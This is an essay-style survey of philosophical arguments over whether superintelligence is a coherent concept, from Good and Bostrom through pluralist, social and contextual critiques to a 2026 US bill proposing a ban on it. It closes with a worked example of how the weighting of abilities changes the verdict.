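# Is superintelligence a coherent concept?

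## What superintelligence means and how the idea could fail

Superintelligence is an intellect, usually imagined as an AI system, that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Philosophers and AI researchers use the word for the last stage of a progression that starts with programs that can do one thing, such as play chess, and passes through systems about as capable as a person. Some of them think the idea is confused. A concept is coherent if it could apply to something without contradiction and its conditions are clear enough for people to tell whether something meets them. A coherent concept may still describe something that never exists. A forty-kilometre-high mountain on Earth, for example, is a coherent idea, although rock is too weak to support one.

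### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) traces the modern idea of superintelligence to this passage. Good cared mostly about one consequence, an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The resulting machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again. But this argument requires only that the machine excel at designing machines. A machine that did this better than any engineer but was hopeless at poetry might start the explosion without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

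The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard wording in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It need not be a machine, and "virtually all" allows a few failures, unlike Good's "all". Good's comparison is more exact because it requires the machine to beat the cleverest person at each activity, whereas Bostrom's "humans" could mean a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, or everybody working together. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom separates some of these levels. A system first matches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence", vastly above that combined level.

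### Bostrom's definition, clause by clause

"Greatly exceeds" is a comparison of performance. It is easy to apply to chess, because games have winners and ratings measure the gap between players. It is harder to apply to legal advice or comedy, because competent judges disagree about what is good, and Bostrom doesn't specify how large the gap must be. Some tasks leave no room for a gap. Two careful people playing noughts and crosses will always draw, and no intellect can do better than a draw against either of them. If many important tasks turned out to be like that, the definition would fail, because nothing could greatly exceed human performance on them.

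"Cognitive performance" concerns results, so a system could qualify without being conscious or working anything like a brain. It is less clear what counts as "cognitive". Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that picking out objects in a cluttered scene, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues all take intelligence, but it is unclear whether they belong in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Performance also depends on surroundings. A server running a language model achieves nothing in a desert without a power source, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. Any comparison therefore requires someone to choose conditions in which both sides can work.

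The phrase "virtually all domains" rules out narrow excellence. Bostrom's examples include bats, which interpret sonar signals better than people do, and pocket calculators. The phrase also rules out what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" systems, which are far above people in some applications and far below them in others. But domains have no ready-made boundaries, so it is unclear how to count them. A system that is superhuman at everything except dealing with people has one failure if that is a single domain, and dozens if skills such as negotiating, teaching, comforting and managing count separately. Domains also differ in importance, and critics take the question of how to weight them much further.

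The remaining phrase, "of interest", keeps the list of domains manageable. People cannot sense electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and few would mark a machine down for failing at the same things. But people have different interests, so a general and a novelist would draw up different lists. The lists also change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then decided that it was not enough. If people kept losing interest in whatever machines had mastered, a definition tied to interest might never apply to anything, however able the machines became.

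### Four charges

Objections to superintelligence often arrive in one bundle. It helps to pull four of them apart:

1. **Contradiction.** The parts of the concept do not fit together, so it cannot apply to anything. "The largest whole number" fails in this way, since adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. A close relative is the complaint that the comparison has no sense to begin with, as if someone had asked whether Tuesday is heavier than Wednesday.
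2. **Vagueness.** The concept may be free of contradiction, but nobody could tell whether a given system falls under it.
3. **Impossibility.** People understand well enough what a superintelligence would be, and nothing could be one, because of limits in physics, in computation or in the tasks themselves.
4. **Uselessness.** The concept is coherent, and perhaps something could even satisfy it, but it is a poor tool for thinking about AI and draws attention away from better ones.

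Only the objections that superintelligence is contradictory or vague challenge the concept's coherence. Someone who argues that superintelligence is impossible, or only that the concept is useless, has already accepted that the idea makes sense.

The charges need different replies. One consistent description of a superintelligence would answer the charge of contradiction, even if nobody could ever build one. Clear cases on either side of the line would answer the charge of vagueness, even with some unclear ones between, since most ordinary words ("bald", "rich") are no more precise. Whether superintelligence is impossible depends on facts about the world, such as how far performance at a task like persuasion could exceed the human best. Whether the concept is useless depends on what it is for, and a word too crude for designing an experiment might still be useful in a warning.

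The objection that nothing could be a superintelligence also conflicts with the objection that the concept is vague. Showing that nothing could be a superintelligence requires first settling what would count as one, which people who make the vagueness objection think nobody can do.

It is easy to confuse one charge with another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel correctly observe, for example, that no finite being could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment. This would show that superintelligence is impossible if the definition covered every possible goal. Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, so a critic who wants to show that superintelligence is impossible has to argue that the limit also applies within those domains.

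### One scale or many

Much of the suspicion about the concept of superintelligence is suspicion of the linear model, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe as the assumption that all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI sits below people on this scale even when it beats them at its speciality, because it can do so few things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, sits near the human mark, and superintelligence sits above it. The model ranks intelligent beings and doesn't describe how fast intelligence grows. But talk of an intelligence explosion often relies on it, because a curve showing exponential growth in intelligence needs a single scale of intelligence as its vertical axis.

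Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the model. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, they think it could show superhuman insight and also make errors that few people would. They also think "human level" is a poor benchmark, partly because it favours what one species happens to be good at, and they ask why apes are not the standard.

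Bostrom's passages about reaching and then passing the human baseline fit the linear model well. But his definition does not mention a scale, and whether it needs one is one of the main points in dispute. Some defenders answer that a system at least as good as people at every task, and better at some, would rank higher however anyone weighted the tasks.

The dispute over superintelligence rests on a disagreement about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum between realism and pluralism, views they often leave unstated. Intelligence realism holds that intelligence is a single, universal capacity. In its full form, it makes three claims: one computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, science can discover that process, and systems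 can be meaningfully ranked by how closely they approximate it. On this view, a dolphin, a person and a chess program could all be ranked on the same scale of intelligence.

Their central example of a realist measure comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is a weighted sum:

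Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected performance in environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight of that environment. The result, Υ, is a single number for any agent. This formula makes sense only if success in one environment can be compared with success in another, and a pluralist would deny this.

Intelligence pluralism denies all three realist claims. It holds that intelligence is many different processes with no common measure, that each can be understood only within the setting it developed in, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method is excellent in a desert but would be disastrous in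 a forest, where navigating by landmarks works far better, so pluralists would say that neither method is more intelligent overall. A realist can reply that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that the problem is the same only in the analyst's description of it.

The strongest form of pluralism gives one argument that superintelligence is a contradictory concept. If no comparison between systems makes sense, then "greatly exceeds" is meaningless. But Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a continuum, and in the middle they put people who will say that one system is more intelligent than another *at a given task*. A definition framed in terms of domains may need only that kind of comparison.

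Pluralism also has a drawback. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. This is the uselessness charge applied to "intelligence" itself, and it would make "superintelligence" useless too. They suggest that a pluralist would do better to study other properties of AI systems, such as how dangerous they are.

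More data will not easily settle the dispute between realists and pluralists, because they interpret the same data differently. For example, AI models improve smoothly and predictably as developers make them larger. Realists see this trend as convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see it as progress on particular tests.

### The word enters politics and law

A bill on data centers that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted in March quoted a call by prominent researchers to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In September 2026, the word became prominent in American politics, with two different meanings. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".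 Trump was renaming a technology that people already have. The next day Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, treating it as something that nobody should build.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, doubts that the concept is useful. "Intelligence" is what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called a "suitcase word", one that holds separate processes such as reasoning, perception and planning, and Sinha argues that such vocabulary misdirects public concern and derails law. Yet Sinha also notes that the legal scholar Daniel Solove has treated privacy as a cluster of related protections with no single definition, so a loose concept may still be workable in law.

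On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence. The summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two parts. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

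The text introduced three weeks later appears to be stricter about the first part. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also describes a system that exceeds human ability rather than just matching it.

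Both versions are much weaker than Bostrom's definition. They drop "greatly" and replace "virtually all" with "most" or "a broad range". Under the September summary's wording, a machine exactly as capable as a person would be a superintelligence, though most writers would call it AGI. Because the bar is so low, the charge of impossibility has little force against the bill's definition. The charge of contradiction is also weak, since a comparison across many domains need not assume a single scale, and the part about disempowering humanity does not compare intellects at all.

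Vagueness is the objection that holds up, because it is unclear whose performance is the standard and how many tasks make a broad range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, which clearly does not establish human-level general intelligence. A prosecutor and a developer could disagree in good faith about such a case, with up to twenty years in prison at stake.

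The bill's list of warning signs makes the problem worse. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the text as banning any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The evaluation group METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason allows that people could argue about whether this counts as "greatly", but points out that "greatly" doesn't qualify "automate". The sponsors themselves had said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so on that reading the ban would already cover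 systems in use.

Another part of the bill avoids the problem by setting a computing threshold. It would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary, according to Stan, defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. A court could check that figure without a theory of intelligence, but it measures the computation used to train a system, not what the system can do. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could leave out the word "superintelligence", but it would need to define "recursive self-improvement", which according to Reason appears once in the present text without a definition.

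## The view that calling something intelligent is a social judgement

Intelligence pluralists say that nobody can rank minds apart from the settings those minds developed in. Some critics of superintelligence focus instead on the person doing the ranking. They say that intelligence is "socially defined", which can mean three things. The first is that the word "intelligent" expresses approval, like "moral" or "rational", and doesn't name a property that a scientist could find in a brain or a computer. The second is that societies decide which abilities their tests and definitions of intelligence count. The third is that intelligence belongs to a person together with tools and surroundings, or to a whole community, and never to an individual mind. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

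### Crane's argument

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who moves quickly from the meaning of the word "intelligence" to the conclusion that there is no such thing as superintelligence. Crane is arguing against AI theorists who hope to discover what intelligence in general is and then program it into a computer, because he thinks there is nothing to discover.

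The argument starts from the difference between thinking and thinking intelligently. People who think badly are still thinking, so "intelligent" is a grade that people give to thinking, much as "moral" is a grade they give to actions. They apply it to reasoning and not to sensations such as pain, but they apply it well beyond mathematics and logic. Someone who is poor at both may understand other people very well. Calling that person emotionally intelligent is a judgement that depends heavily on context, and Crane sees no hidden psychological nature behind it. He thinks the same is true of every kind of intelligence. Researchers who reserve the word for performance on IQ tests have stipulated a narrow meaning rather than discovered what intelligence is.

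Crane allows that science can study which cognitive capacities people have, but he denies that any further question about the nature of intelligence remains. He concludes that there is no single scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and so no superintelligence of Bostrom's kind. He also rejects the "singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence) because it depends on the same ill-defined concept.

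Crane is probably right that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, but an evaluative word may still pick out something with a nature. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and gives health as another example. To call someone healthy is to approve of their condition, yet doctors can study what keeps a body in that condition. Crane could reply that health is many things, such as sound lungs and sound teeth, and that there is no single scale of health either. That seems fair, but a creature that never fell ill, recovered from any wound in a day and stayed vigorous for three hundred years would still be far healthier than any human being.

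Evaluative words generally allow comparison, even without a unit of measurement. Most people would call someone who rescues strangers a better person than someone who robs them. Where people agree on a standard, the comparison can be quite exact. One chess player is better than another if she regularly wins their games, and one surgeon is better than another if fewer of his patients die in equally difficult cases. Bostrom's definition needs such comparisons within each domain. Crane says that people apply "intelligent" to the performance of cognitive tasks, and cognitive performance is what Bostrom compares. Crane's argument therefore counts against the linear model. For it to count against the definition as well, he would have to show that performance can't be compared even within a domain, or make the separate argument that the definition requires adding the domains up into one level.

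His example of emotional intelligence does raise a difficulty for the concept of superintelligence. A remark that comforts one grieving family might offend another, so the standard varies from case to case, and only the people who heard a remark can say whether it worked. A machine could still do better than humans by finding the right words more often. But it is much less clear what doing *greatly* better would mean if a listener can't tell a superb remark from a good one.

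A looser version of the argument appears in the readers' comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. One commenter calls "human intelligence" incoherent because, like "game" in Ludwig Wittgenstein's account, it has no single definition. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, people could argue for ever about whether this was a game, because they had never needed the word to cover such a case. Another commenter correctly replies that a concept can be coherent without an agreed definition. The alien example better supports the charge that the concept is useless, since old words may describe new things poorly. But chess is a game whether or not staring at a rock is one. Likewise, a machine far better than people at nearly all mental work would be a clear case, and the difficult cases would be machines roughly level with people.

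In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) keeps Crane's point about evaluation and adds comparison to it. Curry counts people as intelligent if they are better than others at the intellectual problems that "an interpreter deems worth solving". The interpreter is whoever makes the judgement, so a general might count a machine as a superintelligence when a novelist would not. Even if they agreed about how well the machine solves each problem, they would disagree about which problems are worth solving. This makes superintelligence a relative concept, but relative concepts can be coherent. For example, "nearby" is coherent even though whether a shop is nearby depends on who is asking.

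In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam think "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped human ancestors survive, and that people apply it when someone solves a problem in a way they did not expect. This would explain why chess stopped counting as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it, and a superintelligence might stop being called one in the same way. But one of their own examples counts against treating intelligence as a matter of surprise. Some jumping spiders plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. The discovery surprised people but, as Desmond and Haslam say, changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing all along. A definition that compares performance depends on the spiders' skill at planning routes, not on whether that skill surprises people.

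### Standards that people choose

The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned readers of *The New Republic* that numerical scores make an intelligence test look like a ruler or a pair of scales. He argued that people had learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but nobody had done this for intelligence. The next year the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, wrote in the same magazine that "intelligence is what the tests test". Critics still quote the line as an admission of defeat, and Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, thinks Boring conceded the whole argument.

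The remark is more modest in context. Boring observes that people get very different scores on an intelligence test, that their scores hardly change when they retake it, and that a second test ranks them in roughly the same order. Boring concludes that the tests measure something stable, and proposes to call it intelligence until further research shows what it is. The definition is deliberately narrow, and Boring even wishes that psychologists had chosen a technical term, since the ordinary word means so much more.

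Boring also describes army surgeons who were competent but scored low on the tests. He compares intelligence to an engine's power, the amount of work it can do in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that uses that power. On this account, the surgeons had less power but a good machine, and had probably just taken longer to learn their profession. Their case shows what is wrong with defining superintelligence as an enormous IQ, because a program might outscore everyone on the tests and still be unable to remove an appendix. Bostrom's definition doesn't have this problem, because surgery can be one of the domains it covers.

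Social choices shaped IQ tests. Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, describes how test makers threw out questions that looked like good measures of intelligence if people who did well on the other questions, or people with degrees and high incomes, did not do well on them. The remaining questions were mostly pattern puzzles, memory tasks, arithmetic, logic and verbal comprehension. Scores predict scores on other IQ tests very well and success at school and work fairly well. They predict rationality and creativity only weakly, and prudence and social intelligence not at all. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle listed seventeen ways of being intelligent, including being witty, cunning, prudent and wise. Curry thinks IQ tests measure one variety of intelligence, which testers chose because it predicts success in white-collar jobs.

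Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find similar choices in definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by "most economically valuable work", which ranks paid work above other kinds. Another proposal tests whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The "coffee test", which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, so a system without a body fails. *Levels of AGI*, by contrast, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. It starts as a neutral vocabulary for comparing systems, but then argues that the tasks should reflect what people value besides money, which is not neutral. Other definitions require a machine to be conscious, or to think as people do, whatever results it gets.

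Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition can avoid choices like these, and they don't regard this as a defect. They want people to make the choices openly and democratically, instead of leaving them to large companies, which now present them as technical matters. Their argument is about who should decide, and it gives no reason to think that AGI or superintelligence is a contradictory idea. It does show that "this system is superintelligent" is an incomplete claim until the speaker specifies the standard. For example, a machine that could do every desk job might meet OpenAI's definition but fail the coffee test.

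Once people have settled on a standard, though, a machine can exceed it. Lippmann mentions that the standard foot is arbitrary, but that doesn't make anyone's height a matter of opinion. Similarly, people decided that making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen was worth testing, but whether a given machine can do it is a fact about the machine.

Brock's sharper complaint is that economic standards change over time. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. Brock adds that a definition based on outperforming people at paid work takes all its standards from the people the system is supposed to surpass. The first problem is easy to solve by choosing a date and asking about the work that people valued then. The second is less serious than it sounds, because a pupil can beat her teacher in an exam that the teacher set.

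People can recognise that a machine is more intelligent than they are, however, only if they can check its work. The position on the board settles who won a game of chess, and a patient's recovery is strong evidence of a surgeon's skill. With moral advice or literary criticism, the only check may be the opinion of other people, who might not recognise work much better than their own. A machine could be far ahead of humanity in such a domain without anyone being able to tell. This is the charge of vagueness limited to certain domains, and its seriousness depends on how many domains of interest are like literary criticism.

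Brock also objects to treating intelligence as an amount. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This assumes that intelligence comes in units. An IQ score only ranks a person relative to others, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

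The objection matters because "greatly exceeds" refers to the size of a gap, and a ranking gives only an order. But mineralogists know that the last step in the hardness ranking is a big one because they have also measured hardness in another way. Altman's formula has no separate measure to support it, but many domains do. Hours taken, errors made and patients lost are all ordinary quantities, so one performer can do far better than another on them even if intelligence has no unit.

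### Intelligence in a context

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a tendency that appears under the right conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when struck. Barack and Jaegle argue that the disposition to perform tasks successfully always belongs to an "agent-in-context" and never to the agent alone.

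They begin with a simple circuit made of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket. The circuit will light a bulb, but none of its parts will do so alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit. They turn this into a test. Something with a disposition should respond when the right conditions arise. If it doesn't, and nothing outside it is interfering, someone has credited the disposition to the wrong thing.

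Barack and Jaegle apply the test to three imaginary men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out across Manhattan for the Met without aids. He takes wrong turns, but the regular street grid limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives far more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can only wander. The men share a condition, so the differences in performance come from what is around them. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the notebook and the street grid are part of the system that navigates.

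From this they conclude that intelligence is context-bound, because the same agent does well in one setting and badly in another. It is also task-particular, because different tasks bring different contexts. Finally, it is incommensurable, meaning that comparing agents across contexts is ill-posed. They imagine Fred, a Stone Age toolmaker who spent years learning to strike the sharpest axes of his time, and George, who in the year 3000 produces tool parts very quickly by pushing a few buttons. The question of which man is more intelligent has no clear answer unless we specify which tools each may use.

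A critic can accept that performance depends on context without accepting that the context is part of what is intelligent. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle raise this problem themselves, call it profound, and respond by treating anything that an agent needs for every type of task as background. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and mathematics as well as for finding the museum, so oxygen is background, but his notebook helps with navigation in particular, so it counts as part of the system. They don't claim that the rule settles every case. Oddly, it makes a tool more like oxygen the more widely useful the tool is, so literacy might count as background while a street map counts as part of someone's intelligence.

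Even if they are right, superintelligence would require comparing a machine and its servers with a person who has a library and a laptop, rather than comparing the machine and the person alone. Barack and Jaegle allow such comparisons. They say that one agent-in-context can be more intelligent than another relative to a measure, such as how often each man reaches the museum in a month. This is hard to reconcile with the word "incommensurable", unless it only means that nobody can compare agents before choosing tasks and a measure. Bostrom's definition is compatible with that, since people have to choose the domains in any case.

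The stricter reading would rule out too many comparisons. Barack and Jaegle consider the worry that Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are in different contexts, so even they could not be compared. They reply that some features of a context can vary without producing a new agent-in-context, just as position along a straight line on a graph varies while the slope stays fixed. They decline to say which features these are. If almost nothing may vary, nobody can compare a surgeon's work on Monday with her work on Tuesday. But if enough may vary to compare two surgeons in different hospitals, it is hard to see why a surgeon and a machine that treat similar patients could not be compared.

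The idea of an agent-in-context does reveal a gap in the definition of superintelligence. People's tools now include AI systems. If the people in the comparison may use the machine being tested, no machine could greatly exceed human performance, because people could submit the machine's answers as their own. The definition therefore has to mean people without that machine, and it should say which other tools they may use.

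### Intelligence in a group

Others attribute intelligence to communities. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, observe that no scientist or artist works alone. Discoveries depend on shared methods and institutions, and language took thousands of years of social interaction to refine. They cite research in which groups outperform their most capable members when members have diverse perspectives and communicate well. Claims that AI surpasses human intelligence usually mean that a machine beats an individual at an exam or an essay, and they call this comparison a category error. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, likewise tie human achievement to enormous communities of knowledge that language, especially written language, made possible.

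This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that beating a typical graduate at a typical exam amounts to surpassing humanity. But the mistake is comparing a machine with the wrong human opponent, and a critic can correct it by comparing a group with a group. Bostrom's strong superintelligence, for instance, has to surpass the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* covers the third chapter of his book, which describes different ways an intellect can be super. One is collective superintelligence, in which a large number of lesser intellects together outperform any existing system.

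Rodriguez Louro and Rodger reply in effect that AI systems can't form such a group, because they process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. This description of current AI is out of date, since developers now run teams of agents that divide up work and exchange messages. Their point about diversity is stronger. About 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a thousand copies of a model trained on it might share the same blind spots and gain little from consulting one another. But this is a testable prediction about how well groups of machines will perform, and it does not show that the comparison is a category error. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger do not hold firmly to that charge either. They write that AI will not surpass human intelligence "until" machines can take part in collective, embodied and ethical thinking, which implies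 that machines able to do so could surpass it.

The emphasis on writing could even support the other side. If people owe their achievements largely to a store of written knowledge, a machine that has absorbed much of it has some of the same advantage. Pothos and Widdows see a challenge here, since chatbots can apparently handle language as well as people.

### Whether the word still excludes anything

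Pluralists still have to answer the objection that on their view nearly every surviving species is intelligent, so the word excludes almost nothing. Grasses, for example, have spread around the world without planning, and Desmond and Haslam say that every living species can be considered humanity's equal in success.

One answer is to stop using the word "intelligence" and study other properties. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest studying how dangerous a system is, how efficient it is given its surroundings and make-up, and how innovative it is compared with other agents. These properties are relational, meaning they hold between particular agents in particular circumstances and don't rank all minds in a single order. A virus, for example, can be dangerous to people but harmless to bats. Desmond and Haslam are also willing to drop the word when describing other species. They think it is mostly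 a synonym for humanness, and that biologists would learn more by asking what success looks like to a pigeon or a horseshoe crab.

Another answer is to keep the word "intelligent" and restore a standard for applying it. Under Curry's definition, grass is not intelligent because it isn't comparatively good at intellectual problems that anyone thinks are worth solving. Barack and Jaegle set a minimum for each task. A rock has no potential to play tennis at all, so it doesn't count as playing extremely badly, and Wotto in the woods falls below the minimum for navigation.

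Either answer keeps pluralism from being empty, but neither shows that superintelligence is contradictory. If a standard is strict enough to exclude grass and rocks, some systems meet it better than others, and a machine might meet it far better than people do. A pluralist who gives up the word "intelligent" can still compare how efficient and innovative systems are, and so can describe a machine that is far more efficient and innovative than humans at nearly everything people care about.

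## The view that abilities cannot be added up into one level

Several critics of superintelligence think a mind has a profile of abilities but no overall level of intelligence. When a machine does better than people at some tasks and worse at others, they see no correct way to combine the results into one judgment of which is more intelligent. People can disagree about that judgment even if they agree on which tasks matter and who does each one better.

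### Kelly's squirrel

The technology writer Kevin Kelly brought this argument to a wide audience in 2017 with *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the blog The Technium. Kelly objects that people imagine intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from a small animal to a genius and might keep rising beyond that. An older picture of evolution had the same fault, because it ranked fish, reptiles, mammals and humans on a ladder, although every species alive today comes from an equally long line of survivors. Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either. Nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but both are poor at most of what people do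 well.

Kelly's examples do not fully support the conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea. They show that some pairs of minds have no clear order, but other pairs may have one. Kelly's own list of minds that engineers might build begins with one like a human mind, only faster. It would have the same profile of abilities as a person but get through more of every kind of mental work in a day, so calling it smarter seems meaningful.

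Kelly also makes an engineering argument that superintelligence is impossible, even if the term is meaningful. He argues that no design can be best at everything, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. After two centuries of industry, some machines outrun people and others outlift them, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and Kelly expects the same of artificial minds. But a superintelligence would only have to beat people, who are generalists themselves. It could lose to the best chess program and still defeat every human player. Trade-offs also depend on the resources available, and a computer the size of a warehouse has far more than a brain.

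Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence could not lie at or just above the human level. In chess the limit is clearly well above that level, but other domains need to be checked one at a time.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully that "human level" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it whenever machines reach it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly joked that as soon as something works, people stop calling it AI. The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. It may be unprincipled because it favours the abilities of one species, giving little weight to what people do badly. People pick up language easily, but they struggle with abstract logic, can keep only a few things in mind at once, read and calculate slowly, and soon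 lose skills they don't practise.

Fixing a date stops the standard from shifting, as it does with economic standards, but vagueness is harder to remove. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who tries to remove it by listing every type of mental task, giving each type a weight, measuring how well a system does at each, and combining the results into one score. The formula might include a penalty, so that a system that is very bad at something important scores badly however well it does elsewhere. One such formula, Model X, could give a system an intelligence of 3.56. But there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result, so the precision of the first figure is false.

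This argument would be much weaker if a single capacity lay behind performance in every domain, because researchers could try to measure that capacity directly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that people have several more specific abilities. The statistical evidence for a general factor still needs an answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. Generality then comes in degrees, but along an enormous number of dimensions.

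They expect AI to be "strange", unlike the "familiar" intelligence of typical humans. Familiar here means similar to us. A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works the same way. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and octopuses are more familiar than AI because, like people, they have to find food and mates.

Researchers found that they could make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing it in ways no person would notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had never learned what they seemed to know. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. A single ridiculous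 mistake or brilliant test result therefore doesn't show whether a system is far below people or above them.

If intelligence has no single scale, there need not be a moment when AI passes through the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit, or a three-quarter mark that AI must pass on the way up. Susan Schneider, whose idea of "savant" systems they build on, warns that people who expect a machine that acts just like them to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

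Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose dropping the whole scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but they do not show that superintelligence is a contradictory idea. They write that systems with a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities are a much likelier outcome than one that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Calling the second outcome less likely grants that its description makes sense. They also allow that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so they accept that some comparisons have the same result under nearly every reasonable model. Model X and Model Y differ most on systems with mixed strengths and weaknesses.

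### One system, several verdicts

Whether a system scores above a typical person overall can depend on how its abilities are weighted. Suppose testers set their scales so that a typical person scores 100 in each of mathematics, forecasting and negotiation, and System P scores 300, 110 and 60. If all three count equally, P's average is (300 + 110 + 60) ÷ 3, or about 157, well above the typical person's 100. If mathematics has a weight of 0.1, forecasting 0.2 and negotiation 0.7, P scores 30 + 22 + 42 = 94, which is below 100. With forecasting fixed at 0.2, P falls behind when the weight of mathematics is below 0.125. A physics institute and a foreign ministry could have good reasons to choose weights on opposite sides of that threshold.

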